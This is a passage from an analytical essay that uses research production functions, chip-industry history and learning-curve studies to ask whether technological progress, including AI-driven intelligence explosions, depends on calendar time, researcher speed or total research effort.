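Hanson lists the idea that faster thinking drives this economy's growth among the common myths about growth. He bases his estimate on how long factories take to make their own mass in new equipment, and on the historical trend in growth rates. Factories in an em economy can produce workers as quickly as machines, because a worker is a program running on a computer. Growth is therefore limited by the pace of manufacturing, which does not depend directly on how fast anyone thinks. The estimate also covers the size of the economy, not its level of technology. Hanson expects much of the growth to come from a rising number of ems, so in the ems' subjective time,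 technology would probably advance even more slowly than the economy grows.

Life would be stable for the ems, who could work for a subjective century without much retraining. A trip across the city would seem so slow to them that they would make most physical goods nearby. The whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time but seem to them like millennia.

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. An employer could therefore run one em at a thousand times human speed, or a thousand ems at human speed, for about the same price. The single fast em is better for work in which each step depends on the last, unless it would spend most of its time waiting for the factory.

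## Elapsed thinking time and total research effort

Hanson's single fast em would do a thousand researcher-years of work per calendar year, and so would his thousand ordinary ems together. If technology depends on the total amount of research work, they are equally good purchases. Total research effort, which depends on the number, speed and quality of researchers, is therefore a third possible driver of progress, alongside calendar time and researcher time. The history of chips fits this explanation just as well, because the industry's research staff grew throughout.

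### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Between 1971 and 2014, density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent.

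Bloom and colleagues explain in the 2017 working-paper version that they measured research effort through spending. They added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of a highly educated worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. The result depends on which spending they count. When they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, effort rises only eightfold. When they count only Intel and AMD, it rises 352-fold, partly because Intel accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

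At 6.8 per cent a year, effort doubles about every ten years. If it had been growing at that rate for long enough, the cumulative total doubles every ten years too, and density doubles five times in the same period. The record therefore fits a law with no clock in it:

density ∝ (cumulative research effort)⁵

The exponent r is the returns to research, meaning the number of times technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles. For chips, r is about 7.3 using the lowest estimate of effort and about 2.6 using the highest.

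There are three possible explanations for why 18 times the effort produced only the same rate of progress. First, the industry may have kept to a schedule. Chip makers treated the doubling as a target, and Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet expectations even when the problems became harder or easier. Second, each doubling may have been more difficult than the last. Third, extra researchers may have achieved little because they duplicated one another's work or had to wait for one another's results, in which case progress depended on how much time passed. All three explanations fit the same history, but they imply different outcomes for two changes to the industry.

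| Explanation | Twice as many researchers | The same researchers at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar schedule | No change | No change |
| Rising difficulty | Twice the pace at first, then slower | Twice the pace at first, then slower |
| Extra researchers add nothing | No change | Twice the pace permanently |

Carl Shulman, an AI forecasting researcher, described the same statistical problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He listed three main inputs to AI progress: computing power, human research effort and "serial time/steps". If computing power and labour had grown in lockstep, he wrote, nobody could tell from their history which had contributed more. He thought that experiments, such as running old software on new hardware, could separate their contributions. Nobody can run such an experiment for researcher time, because the record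 includes no researchers whose thinking was sped up.

### The research production function

Economists distinguish rising difficulty from poor returns to extra staff with a formula called the research production function. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves per calendar year, and E is the research effort at that moment.

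The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and if λ is 0, it makes no difference. Economists call the duplication that pushes λ below 1 "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that λ is 1. They argue that dividing research spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits, and that duplication should matter less when staff grow gradually than when they double in a year.

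The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder. Each researcher's yearly contribution is proportional to A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology. If β is 0, a researcher adds the same percentage to technology each year. If β is 1, a researcher adds the same absolute amount, and if β is 2, that amount halves whenever technology doubles. β reflects the net effect of later researchers having better tools and facing harder problems.

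When effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so r = λ/β. For chips, r is 35/6.8, or about 5, so β is 0.2 if λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues found much higher values of β almost everywhere else, including 3.4 for the American economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. In chips, the percentage gain per researcher fell quickly only because the industry kept expanding its research and the technology doubled so many times.

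A post from an economics think tank, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objected to calling this a decline. Chips had become tens of millions of times as dense since 1970, so the latest doubling was a far larger step than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. The formula is consistent with these larger steps. With β between 0 and 1, progress becomes harder in percentage terms while each researcher's absolute contribution keeps rising. Each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971 had.

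We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. Suppose a field improves by 2 per cent a year while its staff grows by 4 per cent, so r is 0.5. That record fits λ = 1 with β = 2 just as well as λ = 0.4 with β = 0.8. For chips, both exponents could be close to zero as long as λ is about five times β. That would mean extra staff had contributed almost nothing and difficulty had hardly risen, as in the last row of the table above.

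### Adding copies and adding speed

The formula's E combines the number of researchers with their speed, although the two may have different effects. Suppose N researchers and all their equipment run s times as fast as normal. In one year of their own time they achieve what N ordinary researchers would, and they fit s such years into each calendar year. So

dA/dt = s · N^λ · A^(1−β)

Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^λ, while doubling their speed multiplies it by 2.

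Now let the researchers be AI systems that benefit from their own progress. If every doubling of technology doubles the number of copies, N is proportional to A and

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is exponential when the exponent on the right is 1, and faster than exponential when it is larger. More copies therefore produce faster-than-exponential growth if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

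If every doubling of technology instead doubles the speed of a fixed number of researchers, s is proportional to A and

dA/dt = A^(2−β)

This is faster than exponential if β is less than 1, whatever λ is. Moravec's borderline case is β = 1, where feedback turns linear progress into exponential progress.

For a constant staff, the formula also gives the research curve R. If technology starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate c, then

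R(y) = (1 + βcy)^(1/β)

This is a power of research time, and it becomes an exponential only when β is 0. For chips, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, it is a fifth power. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the formula implies that chips would have become about a thousand times as dense by 2014, instead of about three million times. By then, density would have been doubling every eight years.

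Unless β is zero, Yudkowsky's exponential R therefore depends on hiring continuing at the old rate per *subjective* year. For researchers at 64 times human speed, their numbers must grow more than seventyfold every calendar year. Software researchers are easy to copy, but every copy needs a computer. The 2008 model already uses the improvement in chips to speed up the existing researchers, so the extra copies would need additional chips.

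Removing this assumption changes the forecast little. If technology initially doubles every two years and researchers run on their own chips, technology reaches infinity after 35 months with an exponential R and after 43 months with the fifth-power curve. A β above 1 would change the forecast far more, because technology would then no longer reach infinity in finite time.

### Difficulty and the exponential past

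The research production function provides a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that any regular difficulty curve that prevents an explosion would also have made past progress slower than exponential. Let β be 2 and λ be 1, with no sudden change when AI systems take over. If the number of human researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows exponentially by 2 per cent a year as long as that hiring continues. Once AI systems do the research, the formula gives dA/dt = A⁰, so progress is linear and there is no explosion, whether the systems use their gains for copies or for speed.

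The claim is true if the number of researchers has been constant, because past exponential growth then requires β to be zero. But Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel's research input had grown.

The history of chips does not fit β = 2 and λ = 1. With density growing by 35 per cent a year, research effort would have had to grow by 70 per cent a year, or about ten trillion-fold between 1971 and 2014, but it grew only 18-fold. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper credits Shulman with the similar observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

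The counterexample also fails for chips at other plausible values of the exponents. Extra copies would fail to produce an explosion only if effort had grown at least as fast as density, and it grew less than half as fast even by the count that includes only Intel and AMD. Extra speed would fail only if β were at least 1, which, with r at 5, requires λ to be at least 5. Doubling the staff would then have made progress at least 32 times as fast, which is implausible. Yudkowsky's conclusion about chips therefore holds, but it depends on how much staff grew as well as on progress having been exponential.

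The same inference would fail for many other technologies. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. Corn yields rose steadily, but only because research on them expanded quickly. These cases show that steady improvement can coexist with an r well below 1, so someone who knows only that AI software has improved exponentially cannot tell whether its r is that low. They are no guide to how feedback behaves, because a better variety of corn does not speed up the people who breed the next one.

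### Time against numbers

Yudkowsky expects a given amount of computing power to yield the least when used to run more minds, more when used to make minds bigger or faster, and the most when used to improve their design.

He ranks speed above numbers partly because Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as often. The company spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research, so it could have afforded to. He infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make. Shulman, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. The reason could also be commercial, since a factory that is obsolete in half the time has half the time to earn back its cost. Intel's choice shows that doubling its staff would not have paid, which could be true even if λ were 1.

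He also describes a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, and more than fifty thousand people on the internet. The crowd chose its moves by majority vote, with about five thousand votes for a typical move, and five strong players advised it. It played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussion forum, which weakens the evidence. The game is also an extreme case, because most of the voters were too weak to contribute at that level.

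His broadest argument is that science as a whole "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists had grown enormously, but he admits that he is judging many fields from a distance. His possible explanations include discoveries that must follow one another, older scientists who block new ideas until they retire, and organisations that have room for only a few people to do important work.

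Yudkowsky also lists another possible explanation, that problems are getting harder, and his evidence does not rule it out. Low λ and high β have opposite implications for fast researchers. In the field that improves by 2 per cent a year while its staff grows by 4 per cent, λ = 0.4 puts β at 0.8, so faster researchers would still produce an explosion. If λ is 1, β is 2 and they would make only linear progress. Poor returns would therefore help Yudkowsky's case for speed if human institutions cause them, as he argues, but hurt it if the cause is harder problems.

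AI systems might also waste less of their parallel effort than people do. Every human scientist needs years of education and has to explain ideas in words, whereas AI systems could copy skills directly from one another. Yudkowsky expects such advantages to help a single AI that spreads onto more hardware. These advantages would raise λ, which would make adding researchers more valuable and weaken his reason for ranking it below speeding them up.

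### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that difficulty would slow AI researchers as it slows everyone else. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing the researchers with AI systems would not make the remaining problems easier, because their difficulty doesn't depend on who works on them.

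Thorstad uses the 18-fold rise in chip research as a leading example, and warns that even a small rate of decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But the growth in research effort compounds too. With β = 0.2, a millionfold improvement in technology reduces the percentage gain per researcher about 16-fold. The same improvement would supply a million times as many researchers, or make the existing ones a million times as fast. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they outpace that increase. Chips are a poor example for Thorstad's purpose because their β is one of the lowest economists have measured.

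Thorstad's objection is stronger where it concerns extrapolation. An explosion requires β to stay low while technology improves by many orders of magnitude, and an estimate from past decades covers only the levels of technology that researchers have already reached. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, so they cannot keep shrinking at the old rate for long. Thorstad also recalls a 1960 model that closely fitted the growth of world population and projected an infinite population by 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

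He adds that Go, weather forecasting and protein folding show the same pattern as chess, with at best linear gains from exponential increases in computing power. This is evidence against Thorstad's main target, a model in which machines become more *intelligent* in proportion to their hardware. It is less relevant to how many copies can run and how fast, because if the software needs half as much computation, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers, or the same number twice as fast, even if none of them becomes more intelligent.

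### Estimates for AI software

For AI software, A measures the quality of the programs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical paper by Li, Gao and colleagues (October 2026), uses central estimates from Chan and colleagues only as an illustration. These are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that AI researchers who use their gains to run more copies would produce faster-than-exponential growth. If they used the gains only for speed, growth would be very slightly slower than exponential, because β is just above 1.

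The value of λ is suspicious, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Some economists allow that λ could exceed 1 if researchers help one another enough, but a fast system can do the work of many copies one after another, so the copies should have no advantage over it. A more likely explanation is that something else grew along with the staff. Shulman notes in his comment that the computing power used in AI grew by many orders of magnitude while human labour grew by only a few, and that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments. Estimates that credit the researchers with those gains will overstate λ.

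If the estimate of r is right but λ is 1, then β is 0.72, and both extra copies and extra speed would produce an explosion. If the estimate of β is right but that of λ is too high because of computing power, r falls below 1 and neither would. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones.

| Case | λ | β | r | Gains used for copies | Gains used for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at a finite date |
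| Counterexample | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Linear | Linear |
| Same history, poorer parallel returns | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Slower than exponential | Infinite at a finite date |
| AI software, central estimates | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | Infinite at a finite date | Almost exponential |
| AI software, same r | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at a finite date |
| AI software, same β | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Almost exponential | Almost exponential |

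Progress could accelerate greatly even if r were below 1, because research effort could grow for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort of AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year on current trends. The computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so AI systems would soon supply most of the world's research once they matched the total human effort.

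The effect on technology depends heavily on λ. Leaving aside rising difficulty, making progress ten times as fast requires ten times the effort if λ is 1, and effort growing 25-fold a year reaches that level in about nine months. If λ is 0.25, it requires ten thousand times the effort, which takes nearly three years. The estimate assumes that companies use all the extra computing power to run more systems, but they could instead give each system more serial reasoning time. Under the formula, using the extra computing power for speed produces faster progress than running more systems whenever λ is below 1, provided the equipment can keep up.

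Google DeepMind already plans its safety work around inputs rather than the calendar. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that automated research will lead to more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which would then automate more research. They assume that abilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort gradually increase, but set no limit on how much can change in a calendar year. If they are right, testing after each tenfold increase in effort would catch new abilities more reliably than testing every six months.

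### Random improvements and the date of an explosion

The equations so far treat progress as smooth and give a single date at which A becomes infinite. Li and colleagues instead let improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement multiplies A by some factor greater than 1. Their model makes effort proportional to A, so it does not distinguish faster researchers from more numerous ones.

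Randomness does not change the threshold. The model still reaches infinity with certainty if r is above 1 and never does otherwise, but the date can now vary. With the central estimates for AI software and an initial doubling time of about four and a half months, the smooth equation reaches infinity after nearly 17 months. In the random version, a few slow early improvements can push that date back considerably, because they delay every later improvement.

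As the date approached, forecasts would not become more precise relative to the time remaining, even if the forecaster knew the parameters exactly. Someone who expected twelve more months, give or take four, might later expect three months, give or take one. If λ − β is known only to be positive and could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain.

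An observer might also take a long time to recognise the acceleration. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements someone must see to tell whether they are arriving at a rising rate or a constant one. If each improvement adds 10 per cent and the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction, their formula gives about 29 improvements. Software would by then be about fifteen times as good as at the start, a point reached 11 months into the 17 months of the smooth equation. A real observer would probably need longer, because the calculation assumes that the observer knows the original rate and sees every useful idea as soon as it arrives.

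The infinity disappears if there is a fixed delay between each improvement and its use in further research, which agrees with Ord's theorem about generation times. Growth is still extremely fast, because the number of doublings achieved is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, that number would grow about 3.7-fold every year.

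## What the history of technology can test

Human researchers have always worked at human speed, so historical data cannot directly separate the effects of calendar time from those of researcher time. But the data can sometimes separate both from other possible causes of progress that usually grew alongside them, such as factory experience, research staff and industry plans.

### Wright's law

Economists usually measure factory experience by cumulative production, the number of units ever made. Wright's 1936 formula for airframes, which Arrow took up, has become a general law for the cost of manufactured products:

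cost = B · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. If w is 0.32, cost falls by 20 per cent each time x doubles. Researchers who compare this law with Moore's use a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = C · e^(−mt)

The two laws look like rival explanations, but they make the same predictions as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If x = x₀ · e^(gt), then e^t = (x/x₀)^(1/g). Putting this into Moore's law gives

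cost = C · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose the cumulative production of solar panels doubles every three years and each doubling cuts their cost by 20 per cent. Both laws then predict a 20 per cent fall every three years. If production started to double every eighteen months instead, Wright's law would predict a 20 per cent fall every eighteen months, and Moore's law would predict no change.

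Chips seem to have come close to this condition for most of their history. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) estimates that the cost of components fell about 30 per cent a year for nearly three decades. Moore (2006) pointed out in *Moore's Law at 40* that the number of transistors shipped grew even faster than the industry's revenue, which had risen a hundredfold since Intel was founded.

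### Forecasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to the data up to a certain year, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. They repeated this with other cutoff years.

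Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tried four other formulas. One was Wright's law with a one-year delay. Another made cost depend on annual production, which would reflect economies of scale. A third combined annual with cumulative production, and the fourth, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined cumulative production with time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind, and the difference in how fast their errors grew was on the border of statistical significance. The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy far more than the choice of formula. In nearly every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured values of w were close to m/g, as the algebra implies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports much the same result. Wright's law was only slightly ahead, and when one law's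 forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

Neither study therefore separates the effect of time from that of experience. Nordhaus's formula could have done so, but Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but predicted later years with large, erratic errors. They concluded that separating the laws would require more cases in which production did *not* grow exponentially than their database contained. They also noted that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law might be much less accurate over longer horizons. This acceleration would be evidence against a constant doubling time by the calendar, but growing research effort could explain it as easily as growing production could.

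Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales. Nordhaus showed in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that statistics alone cannot separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, and that estimates of learning are generally too high.

This mistake can be large. Suppose factories learn nothing from experience, and cost falls by 5 per cent a year for some other reason. Each 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 1 per cent, and demand grows by another 5 per cent a year on its own. Sales, and eventually cumulative production, then grow by about 10 per cent a year. An economist who plots cost against cumulative production will find a w of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that each doubling of experience cuts cost by 29 per cent.

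### American arms production in the Second World War

Wartime production did not always grow exponentially. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required without waiting for it to become cheap. Output of many weapons rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

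Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this as a natural experiment. Their model was

cost = c₀ · x^(−b) · e^(−at)

where b measures the effect of experience and a measures a steady trend over time. This combines Wright's and Moore's laws, as the formula that failed in the earlier study did. In the wartime data, however, experience and time were less closely correlated than in most studies, so the authors had a better chance of telling their effects apart.

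They estimated the model on three sets of data. The first gives monthly hours of labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, partly from Ford's archives. The second, which they took from a formerly secret handbook in the National Archives, gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. The third consists of price indices for categories of army contracts.

| Data | Series used | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
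|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and time had contributed about equally, and kept this conclusion in the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022).

The equal split is less certain than it sounds. The 33 per cent for labour comes from comparing monthly changes in labour and experience. Comparing levels instead shrinks the time trend from 2.2 per cent a month to 0.4 per cent, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the total fall, though there are good statistical reasons to prefer changes. For contract prices, neither effect was statistically significant when the model included only experience and time. The results also depend on an estimate of how much experience factories had before the war, though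 the paper found that no plausible estimate raised the time trend's share above about 70 per cent.

The results may not carry over to chips. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design. Boeing, for example, built nearly seven thousand B-17 bombers, and the design was largely settled after the first 134. Chip makers improve their product by redesigning it, which depends more on research.

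### What the time trend stands for

A time trend accounts for between a third and three fifths of the fall in costs, but this does not support the sidereal hypothesis. The trend includes every steady improvement that didn't depend on how much of the product a factory had made, including discoveries in other industries. Researchers in those industries did one year of work per calendar year, so the effect would appear in the same trend under either hypothesis.

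Other studies that Lafond and colleagues review show that a time trend can pick up the effects of things people did. Bahk and Gort found that the effect of calendar time on factories disappeared or reversed once they controlled for how modern each factory's equipment was. Söderholm and Sundqvist found that a time trend tended to pick up the effect of research spending in renewable energy.

*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a model that includes only production also attributes every gain from research to learning on the factory floor. Modellers can add a separate learning rate for research, but this helps only if research budgets and production have grown at different rates. In the chemical industry, Sinclair and colleagues found that cost followed production experience most closely for the products that had their own research projects,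 so research was partly responsible for the most convincing learning curves.

The wartime model can still be used to estimate how much faster costs might fall if research sped up but factories did not. If the whole time trend came from researchers' thought, and they began to think twice as fast, the trend would double in speed while experience grew as before. Costs would then fall 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, depending on the data. If the trend came from something that follows the calendar, faster thinking would not make costs fall any faster. Slow growth in experience does not cap the speedup in this model, as waiting time does in the thinking-share model, because the wartime model adds the contributions of experience and the time trend. The thinking-share model would better fit a factory that had to try out each new design before engineers could start on the next.

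### Target dates

Chip makers may have kept Moore's law regular by planning for it. The US industry's trade body organised a national roadmap in 1992 and updated it in 1994 and 1997. The roadmap covered the next fifteen years, listing what each generation of chips would require and possible solutions. It later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which by 2001 was jointly sponsored by Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States (ITRS 2001).

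These plans affected what researchers worked on. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes a workshop whose participants concluded that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flatter insulation between the layers. Their conclusion helped persuade SEMATECH, an American research consortium, to concentrate on a method of polishing wafers flat.

Companies also had their own reasons to keep up with Moore's law. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on the law became production goals, and how meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* notes that a company that missed them risked falling behind its competitors. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

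A schedule like this would make dates themselves a cause of progress. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, wafers and designs, usually from different companies. A supplier that finishes a year early may have nobody to sell to, so companies plan for the date in the roadmap. If that date had been 2000 instead of 1999, some of the parts would have arrived a year later, even with the same engineers working at the same speed.

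But people chose those dates because human engineers could meet them at an acceptable cost. If engineers became twice as fast, a company could meet the old date with about half as many, or keep them all and try to finish in half the time. The first choice would keep Moore's law at the same pace in calendar time, even though progress depended on how fast researchers think. The second would move progress ahead of schedule, and a company that chose it might force its competitors to follow. Like the relations that Lucas criticised, a schedule that depends on people's decisions may not hold when what they can do changes.

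The industry's timing seems to have been flexible. IEEE's *IRDS Perspectives* (2023), part of the successor to the ITRS, reports that Intel introduced a new processor every four years in the 1980s and later one every year. A new processor need not be twice as good as the last, so this does not show that the doubling time fell fourfold. The cover of ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) also states that the roadmap is for technology assessment only, without regard to commercial considerations about individual products, so companies were not bound to follow it.

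Yudkowsky suggested in a footnote that Intel might have set its research spending to meet expectations. He thought the idea should be testable, since someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he did not see how to check it with easily available data. Intel's internal budgets might settle the question. If he is right, Intel should have increased spending when the next generation looked difficult and held it back when the next looked easy, so the budgets should vary irregularly even though the launch dates were regular.

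### The slowdown in chips

Setting a target date could not keep every measure of chip progress on its old trend. Until the mid-2000s, a transistor's power use shrank in proportion to its area, so designers could make chips faster without overheating them. When that stopped, serial speed could no longer grow at its old rate, and the trend broke in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept doubling for some years, but chip designers report that progress across the industry has been slower than Moore's law since about 2010.

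Not everyone agreed that Moore's law was in trouble. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) includes a chart captioned "Moore's Law continues unabated". The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since transistors can keep getting smaller after processors have stopped getting much faster.

Neither hypothesis about time predicted the slowdown, so a forecaster who extended an exponential R beyond 2010 would have made the same mistake under either one. But the slowdown changes what each hypothesis predicts for faster researchers. If the doubling time has risen from two years to three, the subjective hypothesis predicts that researchers working at 64 times human speed, with equipment sped up to match, would need 17 calendar days for a doubling instead of 11. The sidereal hypothesis predicts that they would need three years instead of two.

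The former Intel engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay thought that faster computers had made chip designers much more productive. If that means the designers' speed factor s has been rising for decades, and if R is exponential in research time, then chips should have improved at an accelerating rate. Instead, their improvement slowed. Either better tools raised s much less than the engineer's account suggests, or R becomes flatter as research continues. We can't tell which from the history of chips alone.

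It also rules out the strongest version of the schedule hypothesis, in which companies can always meet the target by spending more. A weaker version is still possible, in which they keep paying for doublings until one costs more than it earns.

### Shocks to research hours

An interruption to research would be more informative than an interruption to production. If every laboratory in a field closed for a year, research time would stop while calendar time continued. The sidereal hypothesis, taken literally, predicts that the field would still make a normal year's progress. Hardly anyone would defend that prediction, so we would learn little from confirming that no progress occurred. A partial interruption would test more serious alternatives, but only if we knew what had changed.

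When one laboratory closes, its competitors usually continue, and it can catch up later by reading their results. The closure would therefore be weak evidence about the speed of the whole field. A funding cut reduces the number of researchers but not the speed at which those who remain can think. If progress barely slowed after half the staff left, this would suggest that extra researchers working in parallel contribute little. It would not show whether the remaining progress depended on calendar time or researcher time.

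The effect of research is hard to isolate during the Second World War because American research spending grew very quickly while factories added workers and machines, and the government changed what it wanted from both research and factories. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research figures for individual products. They expected this gap to exaggerate the effects of both time and experience if research had lowered costs, but they thought the problem was limited because much military research aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. Their study therefore measures a shock to production rather than to research hours.

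The evidence from shocks to production is mixed. Lafond and colleagues discuss a detailed study of Boeing's Seattle plant by Mishina, who found that productivity stopped growing when B-17 production was scaled back. He rejected cumulative production as the source of earlier savings. The M-20 armoured car kept getting cheaper to make after its output had collapsed, and the wider data resemble the M-20 more than the B-17. Funk and Magee found substantial progress in technologies that had not yet reached commercial production, so research can advance a technology without any factory experience.

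Longer working hours come closest to a change in researcher speed. Suppose one laboratory has 150 people who work 40 hours a week, and another has 100 people who work 60 hours. Both put in 6,000 hours a week. If the longer hours did not tire people out, each line of research in the second laboratory would move ahead 1.5 times as fast. A difference in results could then show whether the same amount of work achieves more when fewer people each do more of it per week. Shift work could extend the range of speeds, if one shift can continue where the last one stopped. Levitt and colleagues documented how knowledge passed from one shift to another in a car factory, though a way of fitting a part is probably easier to pass on than a half-finished idea.

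### The experiment that history did not run

None of these cases changed how fast researchers think. A war can multiply the number of aircraft by ten, and a company can double its staff or move a deadline, but human brains still run at about the same speed. Researchers at the laboratory with 60-hour weeks spend more hours thinking, but they don't think faster.

A proper test would vary the speed and number of researchers separately. It could compare four hypothetical chip industries that start with the same knowledge and cannot see one another's results. Their equipment keeps pace with their researchers, and chips double in speed every eighteen months when 100 researchers work at human speed. The table shows how many times faster the chips would become in three calendar years if progress depended on only one factor and did not get harder.

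| Researchers | Only calendar time matters | Only researcher time matters | Only total effort matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at human speed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 at human speed | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 50 at double speed | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 at double speed | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The third industry is the most useful because it does the same amount of research as the first but fits twice as much researcher time into each calendar year. No company has ever been able to create that comparison by hiring, firing or changing working hours.

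The experimenter would also have to control the other causes that can't be separated from time in the historical record. Every industry would have to make the same number of chips a month, and none could have a published target date. If factory experience mattered, the fast researchers' chips would then become less than 16 times as fast, and a further trial with faster factories could measure the effect of that experience. Another trial could double the speed of 100 researchers but not of their equipment. If thinking takes up 80 per cent of a research cycle at human speed, their chips should become about ten times as fast in the three years, instead of 16.

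## What AI-assisted research shows so far

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, some of it much faster than people could. A calendar month can therefore start to contain more than a month of researcher time. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build these systems. It dates from 2024 to 2026, when nearly everything else that could speed up AI progress was also growing.

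### Counting an AI system's research time

An AI system's speed factor s on a task is the time a skilled person would need for it, divided by the system's running time. If a person needs eight hours to repair a training program and a system does it in half an hour, s is 16.

The company may gain much less than this. Suppose the system succeeds in half of its attempts, and an engineer needs an hour and a half to check each one. Each attempt takes two hours in all, so a success takes four hours on average. The company gets its repaired program only twice as fast, although the system works at 16 times human speed.

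METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports its results in human time. It measures how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 16 hours does not measure speed, because the model might finish such a task in ten minutes or in two days. Finding s also requires the model's running time.

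Subjective time was defined earlier as the time a person would need for the same *sequence of work*, which can also differ from the time they would need for the same *task*. A system might try a thousand variants of a program where a person would reason their way to one. A person would need months to repeat the system's steps, but only an afternoon to get the same result. Counting by task seems better here because a forecaster wants to know how soon the next researcher can use the result.

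*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) measures AI labour in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the paper treats that number as one researcher's working day. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about ten trillion tokens a day, or twenty million researcher-days. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction and assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

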